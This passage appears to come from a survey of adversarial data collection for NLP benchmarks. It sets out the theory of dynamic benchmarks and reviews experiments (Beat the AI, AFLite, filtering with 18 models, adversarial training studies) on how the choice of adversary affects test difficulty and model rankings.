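Kiela and colleagues also expect repeated collection to reduce the problem over time, writing that "any model biases will be fixed in the limit". Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) examined a mathematical version of this expectation in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They studied whether models trained on the collected data keep improving as the number of rounds grows, not whether a test ranks models correctly.

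In their main model, P is the distribution of all the cases that matter and P₀ is the initial training data. Each round t has three steps:

1. Developers train a classifier hₜ on the current data, Pₜ.
2. Writers find the cases in P that hₜ gets wrong. Call this batch of errors Qₜ.
3. The next training data, Pₜ₊₁, is an equal mixture of P₀ and all the batches so far, Q₀ to Qₜ.

The final system is a majority vote of the classifiers from all rounds, and its error rate on P is the measure of success.

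The argument generously assumes that writers find every kind of error in proportion to how often it occurs, that the labels are correct, that data is unlimited, and that a perfect classifier exists. Training is imperfect, though, and each classifier may have an error rate of up to ε on its own training data. These errors might include important cases, so developers would want to go beyond the first round.

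With perfect training (ε = 0), no classifier repeats an error that writers have already found, so no two classifiers miss the same case. Three rounds are therefore enough to ensure that at least two of the three classifiers are right on every case. The newest classifier alone may still make new errors.

With imperfect training, three rounds still help. Suppose P₀ is the same as P:

- The first classifier misses at most a share ε of all cases.
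- Half of the second classifier's training data consists of the first one's errors. Its error rate on that half can be at most 2ε, so both classifiers miss at most 2ε² of all cases.
- A third of the third classifier's data comes from each earlier batch of errors, so it can miss at most 3ε of each. It shares at most 3ε² of all cases with the first classifier and 6ε² with the second.

The majority vote fails only when at least two classifiers fail, so its error rate is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε². If ε is 1%, the vote's error rate is at most 0.11%. If P₀ differs from P, the bound is larger.

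This guarantee is useful only for accurate models. The bound is no better than the error rate of a single classifier when ε = 1/11, or about 9%, which was roughly RoBERTa's error rate on MultiNLI.

### How progress can stall

More rounds may never bring the error down to zero. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any way of weighting the data and the votes, there is a case in which the final error rate is at least ε²/8. They construct a small group of examples that every classifier misclassifies but that never matters enough in training for developers to have to fix the errors.

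In an example with 800 equally likely cases, the permitted error rate ε is 10%. Every classifier misses the same hard case and 19 others that no other classifier misses, so the hard case is one of 20 in each batch of errors. A new classifier that misses it again, along with 19 new ones, has an error rate of 5% on every earlier batch and 2.5% on the original data. Both rates are within the permitted 10%, so the training counts as successful.

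After 20 rounds, a new classifier can repeat the errors of an earlier one and still keep its error rate within 10%. With 20 different batches in the data, at least one has no more than 5% of the total weight, so the classifier can miss all of that batch and up to 5% of everything else. This can continue forever, and no vote can correct the hard case because every classifier gets it wrong. The final error rate is at least ε²/8, which is 1/800 when ε is 10%.

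Shirali and colleagues describe the cause as a form of forgetting, in which later models lose what earlier ones learned. But in this construction, no model learns the hard case, because it makes up too little of each batch.

The theory leaves room for considerable improvement after the third round, although the result is often summarised as progress stalling there. The guaranteed upper limit on error after three rounds is 11ε², which is 88 times the lower limit of ε²/8 for any number of rounds. The lower limit also describes the worst sequence of classifiers that the rules allow, and better sequences may reach zero error. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* states only that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

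To see whether bad sequences arise naturally, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They trained a base classifier and kept only the examples it answered correctly, so a perfect score was possible. They then trained new classifiers round after round, giving more weight to earlier errors. The average error of the majority vote across 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI levelled off above zero.

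Runs whose early errors overlapped in the way the proof describes tended to end with higher error rates. The correlation between this early overlap and the final error rate was 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on SNLI, while the early error rate barely predicted the final one. This is reasonable evidence that the proof identifies a real mechanism. But the simulation does not establish where large pretrained models would stop improving, because the simulated writers could only return existing examples and the models were tiny. The SNLI base model had about 120,000 parameters and scored 61% on the test data.

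### Noisy labels and a more elaborate design

Incorrect or arbitrary labels make the problem worse, because no model can learn to predict them. Suppose 10% of the cases have random labels and ε is 1%. With two possible labels, the first classifier misses half of the random cases, or 5% of the total, and at most another 1% elsewhere. At least five sixths of the errors that writers find therefore come from random labels. Mixing those errors equally with the original data raises the share of randomly labeled cases from 10% to about 47% after one round.

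Shirali and colleagues prove that noise can remain a large share of the data for many rounds. The number of rounds depends on how far the noise rate exceeds ε. In this example, a test set made only of errors would be at least 83% noise, which is more than in the mixed training data. Their model has no verifiers, so the figures do not apply directly to ANLI, but they show why checking matters so much.

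The proposed improvement is a hierarchy in which developers first run three rounds and combine the three classifiers into a group that votes. Writers then attack the group, and developers add its errors to the starting data for another three rounds. After a third set of rounds, the three groups vote on the final answer. If P₀ matches P, this reduces the error rate to at most 543ε³. At ε = 1%, the limit is about 0.05%, half the limit for three simple rounds.

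Because the constant 543 is so large, the hierarchy has the better guarantee only when ε is below about 2%. Its error also has a worst-case floor, at ε³/2. Shirali and colleagues considered updating a single model directly from its errors. This can reach zero error in theory, but it is too slow or needs too much computation to be practical. The hierarchy needs nine rounds, three times as many as ANLI published, and a team cannot run its three parts independently because the writers might find the same weaknesses in each.

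## Experiments that change the adversary model

Arithmetic can show that an adversarial test may rank models wrongly, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers can build several versions of a test that differ only in the adversary and score the same models on each. ANLI does not allow this comparison because its passages, annotator pay and training data changed along with the adversary. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled comparison with human writers in *Beat the AI*, and Phang and colleagues ran a much larger one with an automatic filter.

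### One protocol, three adversaries

Bartolo and colleagues had people write extractive questions about SQuAD passages to fool one of three adversary models. The weakest, BiDAF, is a 2017 network without BERT-style pretraining. It scored 77.5 F1 on SQuAD's development questions, compared with 90.3 for BERT and 93.6 for RoBERTa. The question-answering training data for all three came only from SQuAD.

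A worker on Mechanical Turk read a passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer in the text. The model gave its own answer, and the software measured the word overlap between the two answers. If the overlap was above 40% F1, the model won and the worker had to try again. If not, the question went into the dataset. The threshold was low so that a model would not lose just because its answer started or ended at a slightly different word. "New York City" has an F1 of 80% against "New York", so it counts as a win for the model.

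Workers wrote 12,000 questions against each adversary: 10,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. They earned $2.00 for a batch of up to five successful questions. The whole project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question. The researchers marked a qualifying exercise by hand and kept reviewing samples of each worker's questions. If fewer than 80% of a worker's questions passed review, the researchers discarded all of that worker's questions.

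BiDAF was the easiest model to beat. Workers succeeded 59.4% of the time against it, compared with 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa. A batch took about 9 minutes against BiDAF, 12 against BERT and 11 against RoBERTa.

Three other people then tried to answer each development and test question, and the team kept the question if at least one of them matched the writer's answer. The share that passed fell from 88.0% for the BiDAF questions to 85.4% for BERT and 82.6% for RoBERTa. Later researchers usually call the three combined sets AdversarialQA.

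### The same model, trained again

Each adversary scored 0% exact match on its own set, as the procedure guaranteed. Bartolo and colleagues then retrained each one ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples. On the test sets, the retrained models averaged 11.6% for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa.

Part of each test's difficulty was therefore specific to a single training run. Another model that scores 15% on the BERT set has not done better than BERT, because a newly trained BERT would score at least as high. But most of the difficulty remained after retraining. A newly trained RoBERTa still missed about 84% of the questions that the original had missed, although it gave exactly the right answer to 73% of ordinary SQuAD questions.

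The BERT figure is less certain than the other two. In a later comparison in the same paper, BERT trained on SQuAD scores 24.4% on the BERT set instead of 18.9%, while the BiDAF and RoBERTa figures do not change. The paper does not explain the difference, which may come from how the researchers tuned the training.

Bartolo and colleagues suggest using an ensemble of adversaries to reduce dependence on any single trained model, much as ANLI's later rounds switched between separately trained RoBERTa models.

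### How each model did on the others' questions

The table gives F1 on the test sets. "All four sets" means SQuAD plus the training questions from all three adversarial sets. "Own" marks new copies of the model the question writers were trying to beat.

| Model | Trained on | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | SQuAD | 70.1 | 21.3 (own) | 17.3 | 16.8 |
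| BERT | SQuAD | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 (own) | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 (own) |
| BiDAF | All four sets | 70.4 | 27.0 (own) | 29.2 | 27.4 |
| BERT | All four sets | 87.2 | 71.0 | 62.2 (own) | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa | All four sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 (own) |
| People | | | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Weak models nearly always get wrong the questions that strong models get wrong. BiDAF trained on SQuAD did even worse on the questions written against BERT and RoBERTa than on those written against BiDAF. RoBERTa, however, could answer many of the questions written against BiDAF, scoring 64.3 on that set without any adversarial training.

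Stronger models can therefore easily do well on a test built with a weak adversary. Bartolo and colleagues warn of this risk, noting that RoBERTa reached 73.2 F1 on the BiDAF set (74.1 in their final table), against 78.5 for people. Most of the improvement came from the better model rather than from adversarial training. Replacing a newly trained BiDAF model with RoBERTa, both trained on SQuAD, raised the score by 43 points, and adding the adversarial questions to the training data raised it by another 10.

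Comparing BERT with RoBERTa is the best check on whether the adversary affects rankings, because the two are close in strength and each served as an adversary. On the set written against a third model, BiDAF, SQuAD-trained RoBERTa led BERT by 3.8 points. It led by 7.6 points on the set written against BERT but trailed by 2.2 on the set written against RoBERTa. Changing the adversary from BERT to RoBERTa shifted the gap between them by almost 10 points and reversed their order.

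The effect was smaller when both models trained on all four sets. RoBERTa then scored 3.1 points higher than BERT on the BiDAF set and 2.9 higher on the BERT set, but 1.5 lower on the set collected against RoBERTa itself. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that each class of model may have inherent weaknesses. The 1.5-point gap is weak evidence of this, since it could be chance on 1,000 questions, and BERT was also slightly ahead on ordinary SQuAD. The difference between the adversarial sets is more convincing, because RoBERTa fell behind BERT only on the one that targeted it.

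### Harder for people, and different in kind

Human F1 fell from 78.5 on the BiDAF set to 76.9 on the BERT set and 73.7 on the RoBERTa set. Exact match declined less regularly, with scores of 62.6%, 63.9% and 58.7%. These scores come from one randomly chosen validator per question, after the team removed the questions that no validator could answer, so they probably overstate human performance somewhat.

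The extra difficulty affected models much more than people, though. Between the BiDAF set and the RoBERTa set, human scores fell by 4.8 points, while the score of RoBERTa trained on all four sets fell by 21.4. The stronger adversary thus produced a test with much more room for models to improve and only modestly lower human agreement.

The researchers labelled 100 questions from each set by the kind of comprehension they required. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those in the BiDAF set. The adversarial questions relied more on paraphrase, and those written against stronger adversaries more often needed outside knowledge or a combination of several facts. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the BiDAF set and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. Writers also asked fewer questions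 whose answers were dates, names or numbers, which models are good at picking out.

Some kinds of question became rare because the stronger adversaries could answer them. Questions that compare two things made up 11% of the BiDAF set but 1% of the BERT set and 3% of the RoBERTa set. Bartolo and colleagues think BiDAF is probably worse at comparisons than the other two models. The percentages are rough because each set has only 100 questions, but this is the kind of omission that worried Bowman and Dahl.

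The three sets still had much in common. After training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 F1 on the RoBERTa set. Training on 10,000 questions from the BiDAF set instead raised this to 39.9, almost as high as the 41.0 it reached with questions from the RoBERTa set itself. The questions that a weak model gets wrong must therefore require many of the same skills as those that a strong model gets wrong. BiDAF, however, scored lower on its own set after training on that set (11.6 F1) than after training on the same number of SQuAD questions (15.7 F1).

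### Filtering with AFLite

Human writing is too expensive to repeat with dozens of adversaries, but filtering existing examples costs only computing time. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced a method called AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". They used it on a collection of puzzles in which the reader has to work out which of two things a sentence refers to. With their settings, it works as follows:

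1. Fine-tune the adversary, here RoBERTa, on a sample of 6,000 puzzles, then discard the sample.
2. Run the remaining 47,000 puzzles through the network and store its internal representation of each one, which is a long list of numbers.
3. Choose 10,000 puzzles at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict the answer from those numbers. Use it to predict the answers to all the other puzzles. Do this 64 times with different random choices.
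4. Give each puzzle i a predictability score: p(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i.
5. Delete the 500 puzzles with the highest scores, as long as each score is at least 0.75.
6. Return to step 3 with the puzzles that are left. Stop when a pass deletes fewer than 500 or when too few puzzles remain to train the classifiers.

One deleted puzzle concerns a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. "Exciting" and "loved" are both positive, so a classifier can match the two words without understanding the situation. After the deletions, 12,282 puzzles remained.

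AFLite uses many small classifiers to find and remove examples whose labels are easy to predict from the adversary's representation. Unlike the filtering used for SWAG, it needs no replacement answers and does not retrain the large network on every pass. It never checks whether the adversary itself answers an example correctly, so an AFLite test reflects one model's errors less than a human-written test does.

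In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) describe AFLite as an approximation of an ideal filter, which would find the subset of a given size whose labels are hardest to predict from the representation. There are far too many subsets to check them all. They also changed the adversary, and the table gives accuracy on SNLI after filtering with each of three models. ESIM is an older network, and the version used as a filter had simpler word representations than the version they evaluated.

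| Evaluated model | No filter | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The models ranked in the same order under every filter, but the gaps between them changed. RoBERTa's lead over BERT was 4.2 points when ESIM was the filter, 9.6 when BERT was and 5.6 when RoBERTa was. As in Beat the AI, each of the two did relatively worse when it was the adversary than when the other was. These scores combine the effects of filtering the training data and the test data, because Le Bras and colleagues filtered both.

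HellaSwag scores also depend on the filter. BERT-Large scored 41.1% on the how-to questions before human checking when it did the filtering, and 63% when Zellers and colleagues used the smaller BERT-Base instead. BERT-Large still came first among the eight models on the finished test, which it had helped to filter. An adversary that is clearly better than its rivals may therefore rank first despite its handicap.

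### Eighteen filters

Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite so that it filtered only the test set. They trained AFLite's small classifiers on training examples alone, then removed every test example that those classifiers predicted too easily. They trained the evaluated models on the full training set.

They used 18 pretrained models, both as filters and as evaluated models, on four datasets: MultiNLI, SNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that require common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Before filtering, scores on MultiNLI ranged from 60.2% for the weakest model, a small network pretrained on very little text, to 90.8% for the strongest, a large version of DeBERTa. The researchers averaged their results over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs, so chance variation in a single run affects these results less than those in Beat the AI.

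Most filters removed more than half of the test examples in the first pass. Stronger filters generally produced harder tests for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa. Guessing gives about 33%. SNLI scores fell almost as far. Most models stayed well above chance on the two multiple-choice datasets, perhaps because those datasets were harder to begin with and the small classifiers could identify fewer easy examples.

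The weakest models were an exception, doing slightly better on three of the datasets as the filter became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on rules of thumb. A weak filter keeps the examples that break those rules, but a strong filter removes many of them because it can predict them correctly.

### Unstable rankings

The ranking of the 18 models changed from filter to filter, even when the researchers excluded each model's result under its own filter. On MultiNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters greatly distorted the ranking. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

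Filtering does not explain all of the changes in rank. Six of the models scored between 89.6% and 90.8% on the full MultiNLI test, so a change of about one point could move a model five places. Phang and colleagues also suggest that when a strong filter leaves only examples that are very hard for every model, the models are close to guessing and luck largely determines their order. With the strongest filters on NLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%.

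Later evidence supports this explanation. Li studied the MMLU exam questions that survived into MMLU-Pro, a harder version whose builders removed questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly. Among 75 systems, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order between the full set and the surviving questions, compared with 16 to 39 pairs for random sets of questions. But many of these systems scored close to 25% on the surviving questions, the score that guessing gives. Among the 35 that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than random selection would produce.

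This means much of the disorder is noise rather than favouritism. Adding examples to the test would reduce the noise, and so could using a weaker filter that leaves in some questions the models can answer. Neither change would reliably help a model that scored badly because it was the adversary.

### The adversary's own penalty

To measure that penalty, Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the test filtered by the same pretrained network. No model rose, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. The evaluated copies were trained separately from the copies used for filtering, so the weakness lay in the pretrained network and not just in one round of fine-tuning.

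Ranks exaggerate this effect somewhat, because if a strong filter scrambles the order, the best models will tend to drop in rank whichever model did the filtering. Accuracies are a better guide, and they also show the effect. On average, filtering with a model lowered that model's score more than it lowered the scores of the others.

The penalty for a panel member's relatives, which Li measured on BigCodeBench, may also have affected MMLU-Pro. Four of the eight models on the MMLU-Pro panel came from the Llama-2 line. When Li added 79 systems derived from the panel's models, 36 pairs of systems clearly reversed order, and in every pair the system that fell behind came from Llama-2. However, MMLU-Pro's builders also reviewed the questions after filtering, and Li could not separate the effects of the two steps.

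Filtering a test with a weak model may distort comparisons less among models stronger than that one. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared how 32 benchmarks rank 20 kinds of question answering model. One was ReCoRD, whose builders had removed every example that an older model called SAN answered correctly. ReCoRD's ranking agreed well with SQuAD's among models stronger than SAN, but poorly among weaker ones.

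The builder of a filtered test therefore has to trade difficulty against reliable comparisons. The best current models will soon master a test filtered with a weak adversary. A strong adversary makes the test harder, but it is more likely to distort the ranking of those models, which are the ones researchers most want to compare.

### Examples that people disagree about

Five people had labelled each test example in MultiNLI and SNLI, and an example needed at least three matching votes to enter the dataset. Phang and colleagues used these votes to check what kind of examples the filters had kept. On the full MultiNLI test, an average of 88.5% of the votes on each example matched. On the examples that survived the strongest DeBERTa filter, the average was 73.2%. The lowest possible figure is 60%, so many of the surviving examples must have had split votes. On SNLI, the average fell from 88.1%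 to 73.2%.

By contrast, agreement was about 91% on the MultiNLI examples that the filters removed in their first pass, regardless of the filter's strength. The examples that are easy for models are mostly the ones that people agree on, so removing them makes comparisons between models depend on the most disputed labels in the dataset. If the vote was three to two, a model that gives the minority answer gets no credit, although two of the five people chose the same answer.

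Phang and colleagues could not tell which of these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more votes on them and testing whether models can predict how people's answers divide. They also considered filtering with several models at once, but this would not solve the problem because every strong filter disproportionately selected disputed examples.

### How much of this applies to human writing?

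Phang and colleagues also tested their models on ANLI and AdversarialQA after fine-tuning them only on ordinary data (SNLI and MultiNLI for ANLI, SQuAD for AdversarialQA). On ANLI's first round, about half of the models scored at chance and the stronger ones scored clearly above it. On rounds 2 and 3, only the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance, while RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in those rounds, scored markedly below it. On AdversarialQA, scores generally fell as the adversary became stronger, but almost all the models stayed above 20 F1.

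As with filtering, stronger adversaries lowered scores broadly, and the adversary's own score fell the most. But in both datasets, stronger models still tended to outscore weaker ones, whereas the strongest filters disrupted the overall ranking of models.

That is only mildly reassuring, because only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had served as adversaries for human writers, and neither was among the strongest filters, which had distorted the rankings most. Phang and colleagues therefore draw no strong conclusions about human-written sets. They advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to judge a dataset's difficulty by its adversary's score.

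Liu and colleagues also included DROP in their comparison, a set of numerical questions that people wrote with BiDAF in the loop. The ranking of the 20 kinds of model on DROP had a rank correlation of 0.77 with their ranking on SQuAD, the lowest among five other human-written benchmarks. Ignoring ties, about one pair of models in nine changed order. DROP's focus on arithmetic could explain the difference just as well as its adversary could, so the result is at most weak evidence of the adversary's effect.

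Adversarial collection probably favors disputed examples less when people write the examples than when a filter selects them. A filter can only choose from an existing pool, and once the easy examples have gone, bad labels make up more of what is left. A writer can invent a new question with a clear answer, and other people can check it before it enters the test. Human F1 still fell by almost five points across the Beat the AI sets, so the problem does not disappear. But agreement on ANLI's labels fell only slightly over its three rounds, even though the adversary became much stronger.

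Repeating Beat the AI with more adversaries could settle the question of rankings. Phang and colleagues attribute the shortage of such datasets to the money and manual work they require, but a test-only version would not need the 10,000 training questions per adversary. At Beat the AI's average price, 1,000 questions against each of 18 models would cost about $13,500. The actual cost would be higher, because test questions need more checking than training questions and stronger models take longer to fool.

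## Experiments that train on adversarial data

Researchers can also keep the tests fixed and change the training data. If an adversarially collected test measures general robustness, training that raises a model's score on it should also raise the model's scores on other unfamiliar data. If only the adversarial score rises, the adversarial test and the tests on other data measure different things.

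Training on adversarial questions may raise scores in ways that better pretraining would not, so these experiments cannot explain every high score. But such training is common, and most of the ANLI accuracies that Nie and colleagues reported come from models trained on ANLI itself.

### Writers assigned at random

A model trained on extra adversarial questions may improve because it had more questions, so a fair test compares it with a model trained on the same number of ordinary ones. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) collected both kinds for *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Of the 984 Mechanical Turk workers in their experiment, 741 wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned these writers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions with no model.

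All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Writers earned $0.75 per passage, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, judged by the same 40% F1 threshold as in Beat the AI. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

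Most of those questions did not enter the final comparison. For each passage, the researchers counted how many of the five adversarial questions had fooled the model. If the number was k, they put k questions about that passage into each of three datasets:

- **fooling questions**: the k that fooled the model
- **random adversarial questions**: k chosen at random from the five that people wrote against the model, whether or not they fooled it
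- **standard questions**: k chosen at random from the five that people wrote without a model

The three datasets therefore have the same number of questions and use the same passages. For BERT, each has 11,330 training questions about 3,412 passages, and for ELECTRA, 14,556 questions about 3,925 passages. Comparing the questions that fooled the model with the random adversarial ones separates the effect of fooling a model from the effect of trying to fool it.

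Kaushik and colleagues then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each dataset. They repeated this with the "original" data added, which consisted of the 23,100 questions used to train the two adversaries. These questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

### Better on adversarial questions, worse elsewhere

RoBERTa benefited most on the three older adversarial sets from Beat the AI. With the original data included, training on BERT-fooling questions instead of standard ones raised its exact match by 9.1 points on the RoBERTa set, 9.3 on the BERT set and 6.2 on the BiDAF set. Without the original data, the gains were 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points, respectively.

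Other models gained less. BERT did worse when trained only on the questions that had fooled it, scoring 25.1% on the BiDAF set compared with 30.1% after standard training. ELECTRA gained about 3 points on the RoBERTa set from random adversarial questions aimed at BERT. When the original data was added, ELECTRA's results varied so much between training runs that the difference was no longer statistically significant. Training ELECTRA on questions aimed at it had no clear advantage over training it on standard questions.

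The researchers also tested every model on 12 question sets from MRQA, a 2019 contest for models that answer unfamiliar kinds of questions. The table shows RoBERTa's exact match scores after training on only the BERT datasets.

| Outside dataset | Fooling | Random adversarial | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical articles) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| DROP (numerical questions) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
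| DuoRC (film plots) | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| RelationExtraction (facts about people and things) | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| RACE (school English exams) | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| TextbookQA (science textbooks) | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
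| SearchQA (quiz-show clues) | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on standard questions gave better results than training on questions written to fool a model on every dataset except DROP, whose question writers also worked against a model. BERT did worse on all 12 datasets when trained on the fooling questions. Kaushik and colleagues count nine of those differences as statistically significant, six of them larger than 10 points.

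Averages over the 12 datasets make it easier to see the effect of adding the original data:

| Evaluated model | Adversary | Original data added | Fooling | Random adversarial | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | no | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| BERT | BERT | yes | 29.3 | 33.6 | 35.4 |
| RoBERTa | BERT | no | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa | BERT | yes | 42.2 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| RoBERTa | ELECTRA | no | 43.4 | 45.0 | 45.6 |
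| RoBERTa | ELECTRA | yes | 48.3 | 49.1 | 49.9 |

The table omits ELECTRA as an evaluated model because many of its published figures with the original data added to the training set are identical to BERT's, probably due to a copying mistake.

RoBERTa trained on the original data alone averaged 46.6. Adding BERT-fooling questions lowered the average to 42.2, with losses on ten of the 12 datasets, even though the model had about 50% more questions to train on. It also raised the model's scores on the three adversarial sets by between 9 and 12 points. Choosing between the two versions by their adversarial scores would therefore have meant choosing the one that did worse on most other questions.

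The harm was sometimes smaller. Adding fooling questions to the original data raised BERT's average on outside datasets from 20.2 to 29.3, though standard questions raised it further. When the questions targeted ELECTRA and training included the original data, RoBERTa did only 1.7 points worse with fooling questions than with standard ones. Fooling questions came last in every row of the table, but the gap depended on the adversary, the model and the other training data.

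### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

Training on random adversarial questions helped almost as much on the adversarial sets as training on questions that fooled the model, and sometimes more. RoBERTa scored 48.0% on the BiDAF set after training on the random questions and 46.3% after training on the fooling ones. The random questions also did less harm to performance on other test sets. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that their results are due more to the attempt to fool a model than to success in fooling it.

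Wrong labels may explain part of the difference, because selecting examples that a model seems to get wrong also selects examples that their writers mislabeled, as happened in ANLI before verification. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, although the researchers discarded everything by writers whose questions often failed the check. Wrong labels are less likely to explain why training on random adversarial questions also gave slightly worse results than training on standard ones, since the researchers chose those questions regardless of whether the model got them wrong.

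Another cause is the mix of questions. Each development set for the BERT comparison had 1,130 questions. In the standard set, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial set and 50 in the fooling set. The counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers who saw its answers asked about other things.

The adversarial questions that replaced the standard ones were often less direct. One passage says that the INX, an Indian stock exchange, will start with a named head and "other staff from the BSE", its parent company. The adversarial question is "Where will the workers of the INX come from?" A typical standard question is which company released *The Dark Side of the Moon*, which the passage states outright.

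In samples of 100 questions from each set, 7 standard questions required numerical reasoning, compared with 11 fooling and 18 random adversarial ones. This may be why RoBERTa improved on DROP. Bowman and Dahl raised a similar concern about tests that omit whatever the adversary can already do. Here the training data omitted it, and models trained on that data did worse on ordinary questions.

An earlier result suggests that a weak adversary distorts the questions less. Bartolo and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored only 2.8 F1 lower on ordinary SQuAD questions when it was trained on questions written against BiDAF instead of on SQuAD's own. Kaushik and colleagues also propose having writers edit existing questions instead of inventing new ones, as DynaSent's writers had done with review sentences.

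### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, so they could not show whether repeated collection would eventually help. Wallace and colleagues tested this with a 20-round NLI experiment. Running that many rounds on thousands of passages would have taken years, so they used ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects including Michael Faraday's life, yellow fever experiments and a badly made squirrel cage. Each model had to decide only whether a hypothesis was definitely entailed.

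Three separate groups of workers wrote hypotheses about these paragraphs. One group wrote without a model. Another wrote against a fixed model, a RoBERTa network already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. The third started with the same model, but the researchers retrained it after every round on all the data that group had produced. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, and other workers labelled them without seeing the writer's label. An example stayed in the dataset only if three out of three labels matched or, after a disagreement, four out of five. This left 7,684 examples from the group with no model, 7,102 from the fixed-model group and 6,911 from the updated-model group.

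The main test was a set of about 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs. Three of the study's authors wrote 680 of them and five other researchers wrote 320, all without using a model. The team removed 21 items that too few people labelled correctly. Individual workers labelled the remaining items correctly 93.2% of the time.

Training on standard data gave the best accuracy over the first four rounds, but more of it soon stopped helping much. By round 20, the model trained on data from the updated-model group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the standard-data model. The model trained on fixed-model data scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

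Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial examples better value, because extra standard examples added little after the early rounds. They stopped at 20 rounds, when accuracy on their validation data was levelling off, so the experiment cannot show whether progress would eventually stall as in Shirali and colleagues' theory.

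Several measures of the data fit this result. Hypotheses from the updated-model group averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for standard ones, and used slightly more varied vocabulary. Their grammar became more complex from round to round, while the other groups' stayed about the same. A model given only the hypothesis predicted the label correctly 69.7% of the time in the updated-model data and 75.4% in the standard data, so the updated-model hypotheses revealed less about the label.

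Adversarial data also helped a model with a different architecture from the adversary's. ALBERT scored 83.1% when trained with standard data, 84.6% with fixed-model data and 85.8% with updated-model data. Its 2.7-point gain from adversarial collection was about half of RoBERTa's. Some of what RoBERTa learned may have been specific to its own weaknesses, although ALBERT may have had less to gain because it was a stronger model.

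This is the best evidence that adversarial data can raise scores on a test that nobody wrote to fool a model. The test may still have favored adversarial training somewhat. Its writers aimed for challenging examples and based their categories loosely on the analysis of ANLI, so the items may resemble adversarial ones more than everyday text does.

### How the results fit together

The number of rounds explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. If Wallace and colleagues had stopped after four rounds, they too would have reported that standard data was better. But more rounds also meant more examples. By the end, even the data collected against a fixed model was better than standard data, so a large amount of adversarial data can help even if the adversary never changes.

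The two studies differed most in how much data they had for each passage. Kaushik and colleagues had more examples in total, but their BERT datasets had only about three questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues had about 700 hypotheses per passage. People writing that many without a model in the loop probably start to repeat themselves, and a model gives them a reason to look for something new. At three questions per passage, writers are unlikely to have run out of ordinary questions.

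The studies also used different outside tests. Wallace and colleagues tested their models on new expert hypotheses about paragraphs the models had trained on, whereas Kaushik and colleagues used MRQA, which has different texts and styles of question. When Wallace and colleagues tried other texts, the advantage disappeared. Their three final models and the model they started from did about equally well on MultiNLI's mismatched test set, which uses kinds of text absent from MultiNLI's training data. They also did about equally well on HANS, which tests whether models assume that a premise entails a hypothesis because the two share words.

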